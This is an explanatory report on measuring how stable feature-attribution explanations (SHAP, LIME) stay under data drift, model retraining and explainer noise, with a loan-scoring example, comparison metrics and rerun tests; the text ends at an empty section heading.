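# Testing and monitoring the stability of model explanations under data changes, drift and retraining

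## What data drift, model drift and explanation stability mean

Banks, hospitals and payment firms use machine-learning models to score people and transactions. Many attach an explanation to each score, typically a short list of the features that raised or lowered it. Explanation stability is the extent to which that list stays the same after data changes or retraining.

A lender might refuse an applicant in March and give her high debt ratio as the main reason. If she applies again in September with the same record, the lender might refuse her again, but this time give her card utilisation, the share of her credit-card limits that she is using, as the main reason. In the US, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the federal lending rules.

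The second letter could have several causes. The lender may have explained the same model again and got another answer, because many explanation programs use random sampling and give slightly different numbers on each run. It may have retrained the model over the summer on slightly different data, so that a new model scored her application on different grounds. Or the model may have stayed the same while the data drifted. Other applicants may now carry more debt than they did in March, which makes hers stand out less. The letter would look the same in each case, but the causes need very different remedies.

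The applicant may have acted on the first letter. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) describes a borrower who is told that a low salary led to the rejection and then works to earn more. A model update then makes the credit score the main factor, so the extra income helps less than the lender's explanation implied.

### A loan model and its explanations

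The examples use a small loan model. It multiplies each of five features (income, debt ratio, length of credit history, card utilisation and account age) by a weight and adds the results to get a risk score. The lender refuses anyone whose score exceeds a threshold.

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as this applicant's refusal. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. The weights of a linear model like this one can serve as a global explanation, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. For more complicated models, analysts often compute local explanations for many records and average the size of each feature's contribution to get its global importance.

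Some models need no separate explanation. A person can read a model with five weights, or a small decision tree that asks three or four yes-or-no questions, and see how it produced a score. Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." Nobody can read a neural network or an ensemble of several hundred trees that way, so an analyst adds a post-hoc explanation, usually a simpler model that approximates the original. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, fits a small linear model to the original's behaviour around a single record. Post-hoc explanation adds a second source of variation, because the explainer's output can change even when the model has not. A readable model avoids that problem, though retraining can still give it different weights or a different first question.

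### SHAP values in the linear case

Much of the work on stability concerns SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee proposed. They are based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among those who produced it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is a weighted average of the extra profit they add to each possible group of colleagues.

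In a model, the features take the place of the employees and the prediction takes the place of the profit. A "present" feature has the applicant's own value. For an "absent" feature, the method substitutes other values, normally from a sample of other records called the background dataset. With only two features, the debt ratio's share would be the average of two changes in the expected score, one when the debt ratio enters first and one when it enters after the other feature. With five features, the method has to average over sixteen possible groups of the other four.

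A linear model makes the averaging trivial. Replacing the average debt ratio with the applicant's own changes the score by the same amount whichever other features are present, so every difference in the average is equal. The attribution is simply

**attribution = w(x − mean)**

where w is the feature's weight, x the applicant's value and the mean that of the comparison data. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) contains a proof for features that are statistically independent of one another. For the applicant the figures might look like this:

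| Feature | Weight | Her value | Mean | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (tens of thousands a year) | −0.1 | 4 | 5 | +0.10 |
| Debt ratio (total debt ÷ yearly income) | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | +0.50 |
| Length of credit history (years) | −0.05 | 8 | 10 | +0.10 |
| Card utilisation (share of limits in use) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| Account age (average, years) | −0.05 | 6 | 5 | −0.05 |

The attributions add up to 0.95, the difference between her score and the average score. Her debt ratio contributes most and is named in the March letter.

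Suppose that by September the average debt ratio among applicants has risen to 2.6 and the lender has refreshed its comparison data. Her attribution for debt falls to 0.5 × (3 − 2.6) = 0.2. Card utilisation, still at 0.3, now has the largest attribution, so it is the reason given in the second letter. Her record, the model and her score haven't changed, but the average score has risen by 0.3, which leaves a smaller gap between her score and the average for the attributions to explain.

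Other changes give the same figure. If the mean stays at 2 and retraining cuts the weight to 0.2, the attribution is 0.2 × (3 − 2) = 0.2. If the weight stays at 0.5 and she pays off enough debt to bring her ratio down to 2.4, it is again 0.5 × (2.4 − 2) = 0.2. An attribution can change because the model, the input or the comparison data changed, and the cause can't be identified from the number alone. Finding it requires holding two of the three fixed and varying the other.

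The comparison needs particular scrutiny because analysts choose it and often don't document the choice. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a linear model uses height, weight and gender, and a record of all zeros stands for "absent". For the same man, gender receives an attribution of 0 if the analyst codes male as 0 and −10 if the analyst codes male as 1, even though the two models are equivalent. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes the same point about lending, where high utilisation does not explain a refusal until one knows how the model uses it and with whom the lender is comparing the applicant.

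Explanations also depend on how SHAP handles correlated features, such as length of credit history and account age, which tend to rise together. One version of SHAP draws missing values from the whole background dataset, regardless of the applicant's other features. For a linear model, the formula above then still holds. Another version draws only values that are plausible given the applicant's other features. This spreads attribution across correlated features and may assign some to a feature the model does not use. Two analysts can therefore report different reasons for the same model and applicant without either making an arithmetic mistake.

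### Data drift, concept drift and model drift

Data drift is a change over time in the data that a model receives. Statisticians classify it by which part of the joint distribution of records X and outcomes Y has changed, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives a compact version of this classification. For the lender, X is the application and Y is whether the borrower later defaults.

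| Term | What changes | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X); P(Y given X) stays the same | The lender advertises to recent graduates and receives more short credit histories. A given record carries the same risk as before. |
| Label shift | P(Y); P(X given Y) stays the same | The share of borrowers who default doubles, but defaulters have the same mix of records as before, and so do those who repay. |
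| Concept drift | P(Y given X) | Interest rates rise, and borrowers with a debt ratio of 3 who used to cope now default more often. |
| Model drift, as loss of accuracy | The fit between a fixed model and the world | A model that nobody has touched for two years misses more defaults each quarter. |
| Model drift, as a change in the model | The model itself | An outside supplier refits its scoring model without notice, and the same record gets a new score. |

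Under label shift, the proportion of each class changes, but the distribution of features within each class stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. In an epidemic more people are ill, but the illness causes the same symptoms. Label shift also changes the risk attached to each record. If label shift raises the default rate from 4 to 8 per cent, every applicant's odds of default slightly more than double.

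Sources use these terms inconsistently. In *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025), covariate shift is also called feature drift, data drift and even "source 1 concept drift". Sources also define "model drift" differently. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* defines it as a decline in performance because real-world data have moved away from the training data. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, uses the term for changes in a model's behaviour, such as those that follow a provider's unannounced update of a hosted model. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), reporting the consensus of an expert group at the UK medicines regulator in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, classify concept drift as a form of model drift. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI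 Systems*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call the field's common terminology "nascent", which seems fair. In this report, "model drift" means a fixed model's loss of accuracy, and "model update" means replacing the model with a retrained one.

These kinds of drift do not always occur together in real data. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, split a public dataset of card transactions into a training period and four later windows. Depending on the window, between 54 and 70 per cent of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution from the training period. To look for concept drift, Ozechi trained a classifier to tell later transactions from earlier ones, then gave it the fraud labels as well. If the relation between features and fraud had changed, the labels should have helped, but they made no detectable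 difference. The fraud detector was left unchanged, and its F1 score, which combines missed frauds and false alarms, still fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last. Some of that fall may reflect a lower fraud rate, which by itself lowers F1, but a model can lose accuracy without detectable concept drift. Rotalinti and colleagues also warn against inferring concept drift from falling accuracy. They cite a breast-screening system whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography machines, although neither the AI model nor the disease had changed.

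Data drift does not always change a model's explanations. If the loan model gave account age a weight of zero, that feature's attribution would stay at zero however old the accounts became. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) shows that attributions can also change while the predictions keep exactly the same distribution. It constructs a model that adds two features and lets them swap ranges, one rising as the other falls. Someone monitoring only the predictions would miss the change in attributions.

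### Robustness, stability and faithfulness

*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods, notes that researchers often use "robustness" and "stability" interchangeably. Meyer and colleagues make a useful distinction between them. An explanation is robust if it changes little when the model is fixed and the input changes slightly, such as when a few pounds are added to an applicant's income. It is stable if it changes little when the model is retrained. Stability also covers explanations that change little as the data drift over time, since a deployed model usually faces both retraining and drift. Variation between repeated explanations of one prediction by one model is explainer noise, which is separate from both properties, and anyone testing for either has to measure it first.

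Under concept drift, some changes in a model's explanations are correct. If rising interest rates make debt riskier, a retrained model ought to give the debt ratio more weight, perhaps 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the applicant's attribution ought to rise with it. An unchanged explanation would mean that either the model had not learned the new relation or the explainer had not reflected it. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) separates healthy adaptation to new borrower behaviour from unwanted instability due to noise or shifts in the data. The two are hard to tell apart because a measure of how far explanations differ gives only the size of the change, which can be the same whether the cause is a real change in borrowers or chance variation from resampling. Distinguishing them requires separate evidence about whether the relation between records and defaults has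 changed.

A stable explanation can also be false. A program that printed "debt ratio too high" on every refusal would pass any stability test but reveal nothing about the model. Stability therefore differs from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually uses. In a study of one fraud dataset and one type of detector, Ozechi found that the order of important features stayed much the same from window to window while scores on a direct test of faithfulness fell.

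For lenders, faithfulness is a legal requirement. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines regulatory commentary requiring that disclosed reasons "relate only to those factors actually scored". The requirement is partly meant to prevent discrimination, since a lender could otherwise cite an innocuous factor when a protected characteristic had decided the case. If a lender updated its model over the summer but kept sending the reasons it gave in March, the reasons in its letters would be very stable but quite possibly unlawful. The applicant's two conflicting letters, by contrast, may both have been accurate when the lender sent them.

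Even a faithful explanation shows only how a feature affects the model's prediction, not how much information it gives about the borrower. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* distinguishes the two. Once a lender knows an applicant's payment history and recent credit inquiries, her credit utilisation may add little information about whether she will default, even when it counts heavily against her in the model.

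## Measuring how far two explanations differ

If a lender retrains its loan model and explains an old refusal again, the attributions will almost always change slightly. To decide whether the change matters, the lender has to measure how large it is, and the common measures can give very different results for the same pair of explanations.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies what they would count as disagreement between two explanations of the same prediction. Twenty-one named a different set of top features, 19 a reversed sign on a top feature, and 18 a different order among the top features. Sixteen also checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. Twenty-four thought values from different explanation methods were not directly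 comparable, so raw values mattered much less.

That objection is weaker in a stability test, which runs the same method twice, but the values are still comparable only if the model's output stays on the same scale. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to a logistic regression and a neural network, and treats magnitudes from the two models as incomparable for this reason. A lender that replaced one type of model with the other would face the same problem.

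### A worked example

Suppose the loan model refuses an applicant both before and after retraining, with these attributions:

| Feature | Before | Rank | After | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Card utilisation | 0.22 | 2 | 0.19 | 4 |
| Income | 0.20 | 3 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Length of credit history | 0.19 | 4 | 0.22 | 2 |
| Account age | 0.09 | 5 | 0.09 | 5 |

If the lender's letter gives two reasons, the second has changed from card utilisation to length of credit history. The applicant can pay down a card, but she can only wait for her credit history to lengthen.

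*A Novel Evaluation Methodology for Supervised Feature Ranking Algorithms* (Overschie, 2021) treats stability separately for three forms of output: importance scores, a set of selected features, and a ranking. An attribution can be read in all three ways, which is why many metrics apply to it. In the formulas below, a and b are the two lists of attributions, n is the number of features, and k is the number of top features compared, here two.

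| Metric | Formula | Range | Score here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² | 0 upwards; 0 means identical | 0.04 |
| Cosine similarity | Σaᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²) | −1 to 1 | 0.996 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 − 6Σdᵢ² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the change in rank | −1 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Kendall correlation | (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs | −1 to 1 | 0.4 |
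| Top-k overlap (Jaccard) | features in both top-k sets ÷ features in either | 0 to 1 | 0.33 |
| Rank-biased overlap | (1 − p) Σ pˡ⁻¹Aₗ + pⁿ, where Aₗ is the share of the top l features in common | 0 to 1 | 0.88 (p = 0.8) |
| Sign agreement | features in both top-k sets with the same sign ÷ k | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Consistent direction of contribution | 1 if every feature in either top-k set has the same sign in both explanations | 0 or 1 | 1 |
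| Signed-set agreement | 1 if both top-k sets hold the same features with the same signs | 0 or 1 | 0 |

### Comparing the numbers

Only two attributions have changed, each by 0.03, so the Euclidean distance is √(0.03² + 0.03²), or about 0.042. The cosine similarity is 0.2217 ÷ 0.2226, or about 0.996. Someone who saw only these two scores would conclude that the explanation had barely changed.

Neither formula accounts for rank. Suppose retraining had instead raised card utilisation from 0.22 to 0.25 and lowered credit history from 0.19 to 0.16. The Euclidean distance would again be 0.042 and the cosine 0.996, but the order of the features, and therefore the letter, would not have changed.

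Euclidean distance is in the units of the model's output, so a value of 0.04 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the attributions are. Dividing it by the length of the original list, √Σaᵢ², gives a relative change, here 9 per cent. Cosine similarity does not depend on scale, so if retraining doubled every attribution, the cosine would be exactly 1, although the model's scores would be twice as far from the average. One dominant feature can also mask changes in the others. If the debt attribution were 3.0 instead of 0.30 in both explanations, the cosine would rise to 0.9999 even though the second reason would still have changed.

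### Comparing the order

Card utilisation and credit history each move two places, so the squared rank changes add up to 8 and Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6. Kendall's coefficient counts the pairs of features that keep or switch their order. Three of the ten pairs have switched, so it is (7 − 3) ÷ 10, or 0.4. Kendall is easier to interpret, since a score of 0.4 always means that 30 per cent of pairs have reversed. Spearman squares the rank changes, so it gives more weight to large moves.

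Both coefficients treat the top and bottom of the list alike. Spearman would still be 0.6 and Kendall 0.4 whether the features ranked first and third had swapped places or those ranked third and fifth. This becomes a serious weakness when there are many features. In a model with 376 features, the number in Ozechi's fraud data, nearly two-thirds of the pairs Kendall counts come entirely from the bottom 300, and no analyst would report any of those features as a reason. Analysts also usually rank features by absolute value, which hides reversals of sign.

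Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between features. Card utilisation and income were only 0.02 apart before retraining, yet their swap counts as much as one between features that were far apart. One remedy is to treat features as tied when explainer noise is larger than the gap between them. This matches the traditional statistical view of a tie, which Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, describe as uncertainty about which item comes first.

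Kendall's coefficient has two versions that handle ties differently. Tau-a is the average score over every way of breaking the ties at random, and it suits comparisons with a reference ranking, such as the deployed model's explanation. Tau-b corrects for the information lost to ties, and it suits comparisons where neither ranking is the reference. If noise makes the middle three features of the loan example indistinguishable in both explanations, tau-a is 0.7 and tau-b is 1, compared with 0.4 without the ties. Most of the apparent instability therefore depends on whether a difference of 0.01 to 0.03 is real.

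Software that breaks ties arbitrarily can also inflate agreement. Corsi and Urbano show this for search results, where sorting tied documents by their identifier puts them in the same order in both lists. Features with an attribution of exactly zero can cause the same error if the program sorts them by column number.

### Comparing the top reasons

Top-k overlap is the measure closest to what the applicant sees. The top-two lists of the two explanations contain three different features and share one of them, so the Jaccard index is one third. Krishna and colleagues use a variant called feature agreement, which divides the number of shared features by k and gives one half for the same pair. Reports need to state which version they use, because a threshold of 0.5 is much stricter for the Jaccard index than for feature agreement.

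Overlap does not account for order within the top k. At k = 4 the loan explanations overlap perfectly, even though two of the four features have swapped places. Rank agreement, another of Krishna and colleagues' metrics, counts only features in the same position in both explanations and gives 0.5. Overlap also depends on the choice of k, since a minor swap between second and third place changes top-2 overlap but not top-3 overlap.

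Rank-biased overlap avoids a single cut-off. *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) introduced it for lists that may be incomplete or have only some members in common, such as the results of two search engines. It takes the share of members that two lists have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, then computes a weighted average of these shares in which each depth counts p times as much as the one before. For the loan explanations, the shares at the five depths are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1.

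A small p puts nearly all the weight on the first few places. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets p to 1 − 1/n to spread the weight over the whole list. With five features, p is 0.8 and the score is 0.88, compared with 0.83 at p = 0.5. Unlike the rank correlations, the score depends on where in the list the change occurs. At p = 0.8, it would be 0.72 if the first and third features had swapped places and 0.93 if the third and fifth had.

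These scores are high partly because both lists contain the same five features, so they must overlap completely by the fifth position. Only lists with no features in common score zero. Even a complete reversal of the order would score 0.53 at p = 0.8, so a score of 0.88 reflects a larger change than it first appears.

### Comparing the signs

All the attributions in the loan example are positive, so a metric that compares only signs cannot detect the change. However, a reversed sign is often the most damaging kind of disagreement. An interviewee in the study by Krishna and colleagues described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

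Sign agreement comes from Krishna and colleagues. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) introduced the other two signed measures in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* as measures of disagreement, and Meyer and colleagues reversed them so that higher scores mean more stability. Brunet and colleagues illustrate them with four features whose attributions are 0.4, 0.7, −0.9 and −0.1 in one explanation and −0.5, 0.8, −0.7 and 0.3 in the other. The top feature by magnitude differs, so signed-set agreement is 0 at k = 1. The top two features are the same and have the same signs, so agreement rises to 1 at k = 2. It falls back to 0 at k = 3 because the third feature to enter the set has an attribution of 0.4 in one explanation and −0.5 in the other.

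Each of these measures fails to distinguish some kinds of change. Consistent direction of contribution equals 1 even if the leading feature drops to last place, as long as its sign stays the same. Signed-set agreement is 0 whether one marginal feature in the top k is swapped for another or all of them are replaced. Sign agreement gives partial credit, but it does not show whether a feature left the top k or reversed its sign.

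Reporting all three helps to separate these cases. Meyer and colleagues retrained neural networks on a dataset of loan applications after adding random noise to the records, then compared the top three features:

| Explainer | Sign agreement | Consistent direction | Signed-set agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| LIME | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

The two explainers look equally unstable on sign agreement and signed-set agreement, but they differ on consistent direction. SHAP's top features were mostly replaced by others without changing sign, whereas in more than half of LIME's cases at least one top feature changed sign. An applicant would probably find the LIME explanations harder to reconcile.

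The choice of k matters here too, because small attributions change sign easily. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) compares SHAP explanations of a neural network and a boosted-tree model. On one clinical dataset, sign agreement was 0.97 for the top feature, 0.75 for the top five and 0.41 for all features.

### Correcting for chance

Top-k overlap tends to move the other way and rise with k, even between unrelated explanations. Two random selections of k features out of n share k²/n features on average, so the expected feature agreement is k/n. For the five-feature loan model, the expected Jaccard index between random selections is 0.30 at k = 2, 0.46 at k = 3 and 0.68 at k = 4. The applicant's top-2 overlap of 0.33 is barely above the 0.30 expected by chance.

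The number of features has the opposite effect. Using kernel SHAP and the top five features, Meyer and colleagues report a sign agreement of 0.84 on an income dataset with six features and 0.70 on the loan dataset, which has 23. The loan result is clearly more impressive despite the lower score, because two random choices of five features share on average only 22 per cent of them when there are 23 to choose from, compared with 83 per cent when there are six. This comparison with chance is rough, since sign agreement also requires matching signs.

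Ludmila Kuncheva's stability index, which she proposed in 2007 for selected feature sets, subtracts the expected overlap and rescales the rest. If r features are common to both sets, then

**Kuncheva index = (r − k²/n) ÷ (k − k²/n)**

The index is 1 for identical sets, about 0 for unrelated ones and negative for sets that overlap less than expected by chance, with a minimum of −1. It is undefined when k equals n. For the loan example at k = 2 it is (1 − 0.8) ÷ (2 − 0.8), or 0.17, and at k = 3 it is again 0.17. The Jaccard index rises from 0.33 to 0.50 between the two, but only because k is larger.

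Kuncheva's formula needs sets of equal size. Sarah Nogueira, Konstantinos Sechidis and Gavin Brown later generalised it to any number of sets, which may differ in size:

**Nogueira index = 1 − (average variance of selection) ÷ (k̄/n × (1 − k̄/n))**

Here k̄ is the average set size. If a feature appears in a fraction f of M sets, its selection variance is f(1 − f) × M/(M − 1), which is largest when the feature appears in half the sets. For two sets of equal size, the result equals Kuncheva's index. Like the Jaccard index, both indices are insensitive to order and sign.

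A score above zero on either index is easy to reach. Both indices assume that every set of features is equally likely by chance, but two models trained on nearly the same loan data will have much in common. Hwang and colleagues therefore use a random baseline in which both rankings are random variations on one central order. In this Mallows model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to q raised to the number of feature pairs whose order differs from the central one. At q = 0 the ranking always matches the central order, and as q approaches 1 every ranking becomes equally likely. They simulate pairs of rankings for q between 0.3 and 0.5, calculate the average distance at each value of q and use the lowest average as a threshold.

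For magnitudes they use a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total T at random among the features. A leading group of r features receives a share ρ of the total on average, and a larger κ keeps the random draws closer to that average. The expected squared distance between two draws is

**2T² ÷ (κ + 1) × (1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(n − r))**

With their settings for ρ, κ and r and a total of 1, the square root of this expression is between 0.21 and 0.45 for the loan model. The observed Euclidean distance of 0.04 is far below that range. The Mallows baseline for top-2 Jaccard distance (one minus the overlap) is about 0.37 to 0.55, and the observed distance of 0.67 is above it. The retraining therefore passes on magnitude but fails on ranking. Hwang and colleagues also found this split when they reran SHAP on fixed models.

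The baselines also have weaknesses. Hwang and colleagues chose q ≈ 0.4 because it matched the variability they observed, so their threshold describes typical variation more than it provides an independent standard. They call the baselines "pragmatic yardsticks" and do not present them as significance tests. The Mallows threshold can also be redundant for short lists. A top-2 Jaccard distance can only be 0, 0.67 or 1, so any change exceeds a threshold of 0.37. Hwang and colleagues note the same effect in their top-k results, where the share of comparisons above the threshold is the share in which the set changed. A lender could instead measure how far explanations differ between repeated runs on its own unchanged model, which requires no assumed distribution.

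### From pairs to a summary

A stability test usually involves many records and several retrained models. One design compares the deployed model's explanation with that of each retrained model, which indicates whether an update might contradict the reasons given in letters already sent. Another compares every pair of models, which measures how variable the training process is. Brunet and colleagues use the second design and average over all pairs for each person before looking across people. With 100 models, there are 4,950 pairs per person. The average of their signed-set measure then estimates the probability that this person's top reasons would differ if the lender switched to another equally good model.

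Pairs of runs are not independent observations. Five runs produce ten pairs, and if four runs agree perfectly and the fifth differs, that one run makes four of the ten pairs disagree. Hwang and colleagues warn about this in their own counts. Confidence intervals that treat every pair as independent will be too narrow, so the analyst should resample whole models and whole records rather than pairs.

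A test of individual explanations has to calculate the metric for each record before averaging, because averaging the attributions first can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a second applicant's attributions change in the opposite way to those in the example, so that card utilisation replaces credit history as the second reason. Across the two applicants, the average attribution for each of those features is 0.205 both before and after. Global importance is therefore unchanged, even though each applicant receives a different second reason.

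Even then, very different outcomes can have the same mean. Among 1,000 refused applicants with three reasons each, an average Jaccard overlap of 0.9 could mean that 200 people had one reason replaced, or that 100 people received three entirely new reasons and everyone else's stayed the same. The second result is more troubling, and someone should look at those 100 cases. A useful summary therefore gives the mean, the median, the lowest 5 per cent and the share of people whose leading reason changed. The lender should calculate these figures separately for refused applicants, because only they receive the reasons.

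*The best way to select features?* (Man and Chan, 2020) proposes an instability index based on the ranks of individual features. It is calculated by taking the variance of each feature's rank over many runs, averaging it over the top k features and taking the square root. The result is in ranks, so an index of 2 means that a top feature typically moves by about two places. Hwang and colleagues give a fuller report for a single record, with each feature's median attribution, its range of ranks and how often it reached the top three. For one credit applicant, to whom the model gave a 94 per cent probability of being a bad risk, no feature reached the top three in more than three of five runs. The median applicant in the dataset had three features that did so in at least four runs. An average over the dataset would have hidden the instability of the first applicant's explanation.

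*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) describes a stricter alternative, which keeps only the statements on which every sufficiently accurate model agrees. If the two loan models were the only candidates, the lender could still report that all five features raised the applicant's risk, that the debt ratio mattered most and that account age mattered least, but would leave the middle three unranked. This approach avoids claiming more than the data support, but one unusual model can remove a statement on which all the others agree.

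### Matching the metric to the use

For letters to individuals, k should equal the number of reasons in the letter. A global report should compare the order of the whole list and show whether each feature usually pushes predictions in one direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* reports, for each feature, the share of records whose attributions have the majority sign, which shows when positive and negative attributions cancel in an average.

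Automatic monitoring benefits from using both Euclidean distance and top-k overlap. Euclidean distance changes gradually and can reveal a slow trend before any feature changes rank, while top-k overlap jumps when the reported reasons change. Monitoring systems may also use NDCG, a ranking score from web search, or tests on whole distributions of attributions. None of these metrics measures a change in the prediction itself, which needs a separate check.

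| Use | Main metric | Report beside it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons told to a person | Signed-set agreement, with k equal to the number of reasons given | Top-k overlap, consistent direction, share of people with a new leading reason, worst cases | Near-tied features change places because of explainer noise |
| Global report | Kendall correlation or rank-biased overlap on global importance | Range of ranks and majority-sign share for each feature | Opposite changes in individual explanations cancel out |
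| Automatic monitoring | Relative Euclidean distance together with chance-corrected top-k overlap | Variation between reruns of the unchanged model, lowest 5 per cent of records | A threshold borrowed from another model or dataset |

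## Testing the explanation while the model stays fixed

Before a lender can interpret a change in its explanations after retraining, it needs to know how much they vary when the model has not changed. It can measure explainer noise by explaining the same record several times, and robustness by explaining slightly altered copies of that record.

### Why repeated explanations differ

An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every combination of present and absent features. The five-feature loan model has only 32 combinations, but a model with 23 features has more than 8 million. Kernel SHAP, which works with any type of model, runs the model on a sample of combinations and estimates the attributions by weighted regression, so the attributions vary slightly from sample to sample.

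The background dataset is usually a random sample as well, often of just 100 training records. In the loan model, each attribution is w(x − mean), and the mean of K random records has a standard deviation of s/√K, where s is the feature's standard deviation among applicants. Suppose s is 1 for the debt ratio and 0.3 for card utilisation. With 100 records, the two attributions then have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.03. In September the applicant's attributions were 0.2 for debt and 0.3 for utilisation. If the two vary independently, the gap of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.058, so about one run in 23 would rank debt first. With 1,600 records, the standard deviations would be a quarter as large, and the order would almost never reverse.

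LIME fits its linear model to the original model's scores for artificial records around the applicant, giving more weight to the nearest records. Each run generates new records, so the coefficients change. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured this effect on a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that uses US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. Patel explained the predictions for 120 people several times, changing only the seed, the number that determines a program's random draws. Age's share of the total attribution changed about five times as much between LIME runs as between kernel SHAP runs. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for kernel SHAP.

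Patel gave the two methods different computing budgets, which may account for part of the gap. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) used the same background data and number of samples for both. SHAP's rankings were still generally more stable than LIME's on four datasets.

TreeSHAP, a method for decision trees and tree ensembles, does not have this problem. It uses the structure of the trees to compute Shapley values exactly, with "zero estimation variability", according to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). For a given tree model and settings, every run gives the same numbers. But the settings may include a background dataset, and changing that dataset can change the attributions, as in the September letter. A lender that uses TreeSHAP should therefore save the background dataset along with the model.

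### The rerun test

For a rerun test, the lender chooses a reference set, a fixed set of records that it will explain again in every later test. It keeps the model unchanged, explains each record several times with different seeds and compares each pair of runs. The differences between runs form a noise floor, and Patel counts a later change as large only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of those differences.

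Without retraining the forest, Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, trying six ways of drawing the bands. The median change in kernel SHAP's attribution for age was between 2.4 and 59 times its noise floor. LIME's median change exceeded its own noise floor in only two of the six cases. Without the reruns, all six LIME changes would have looked like effects of the banding.

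Patel used the same seed before and after banding, so both explanations shared their random draws, whereas the noise floor comes from comparing runs with different seeds. Sharing a seed is a good way to isolate an effect because it removes much of the noise. A LIME change below the floor may therefore be real, but nobody could detect it by comparing two runs with different seeds.

The rerun test measures only the noise from the explainer. To compare that noise with the variation from training, Hwang and colleagues use two seeds. The model seed controls training and the choice of model settings, while the explainer seed controls which records enter the background dataset. They train five models with different model seeds and explain them with the same explainer seed, then take one model and explain it with five explainer seeds. A lender should use more samples if most of the disagreement comes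 from the explainer, but they will help little if most of it comes from the model.

Hwang and colleagues applied this protocol to four datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. The percentages below come from rerunning kernel SHAP on one of the neural networks, an FT-Transformer, with 100 random background records.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Larger source of disagreement | Pairs of runs with different top-three sets | People whose leading feature varied over five runs |
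|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | Usually the model | 28% | 8% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Usually the model | 30% | 11% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | The explainer | 24% | Not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | The explainer | 49% | 68% |

The pattern makes sense, since a model learns much the same thing each time from 36,000 training records, while the explainer still uses only 100 of them. But two small and two large datasets are not enough to establish that size is the cause. The last row is the most worrying for lenders, because in Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting missed payments, two out of three people could have received a different leading reason just because the lender ran the explainer again.

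Confident predictions do not guarantee stable explanations. Hwang and colleagues compared the stability of explanations for predictions with probabilities above 0.9 or below 0.1 with that for predictions between 0.4 and 0.6. The uncertain group generally had less stable explanations, but on Give Me Some Credit the confident group was less stable for several types of model. This is probably because many confident predictions have small, similar attributions that a little noise can reorder. A lender that limits its rerun test to borderline applicants could therefore miss unstable explanations.

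With ten features or fewer, kernel SHAP's budget in these experiments covered every combination of features, so only the background data should have varied. German Credit has 65,536 combinations, and the program used at most 1,024 of them. The explainer seed did not control which ones it used, so the German Credit figures mix noise from the background data with noise from the choice of combinations.

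### Reducing the noise

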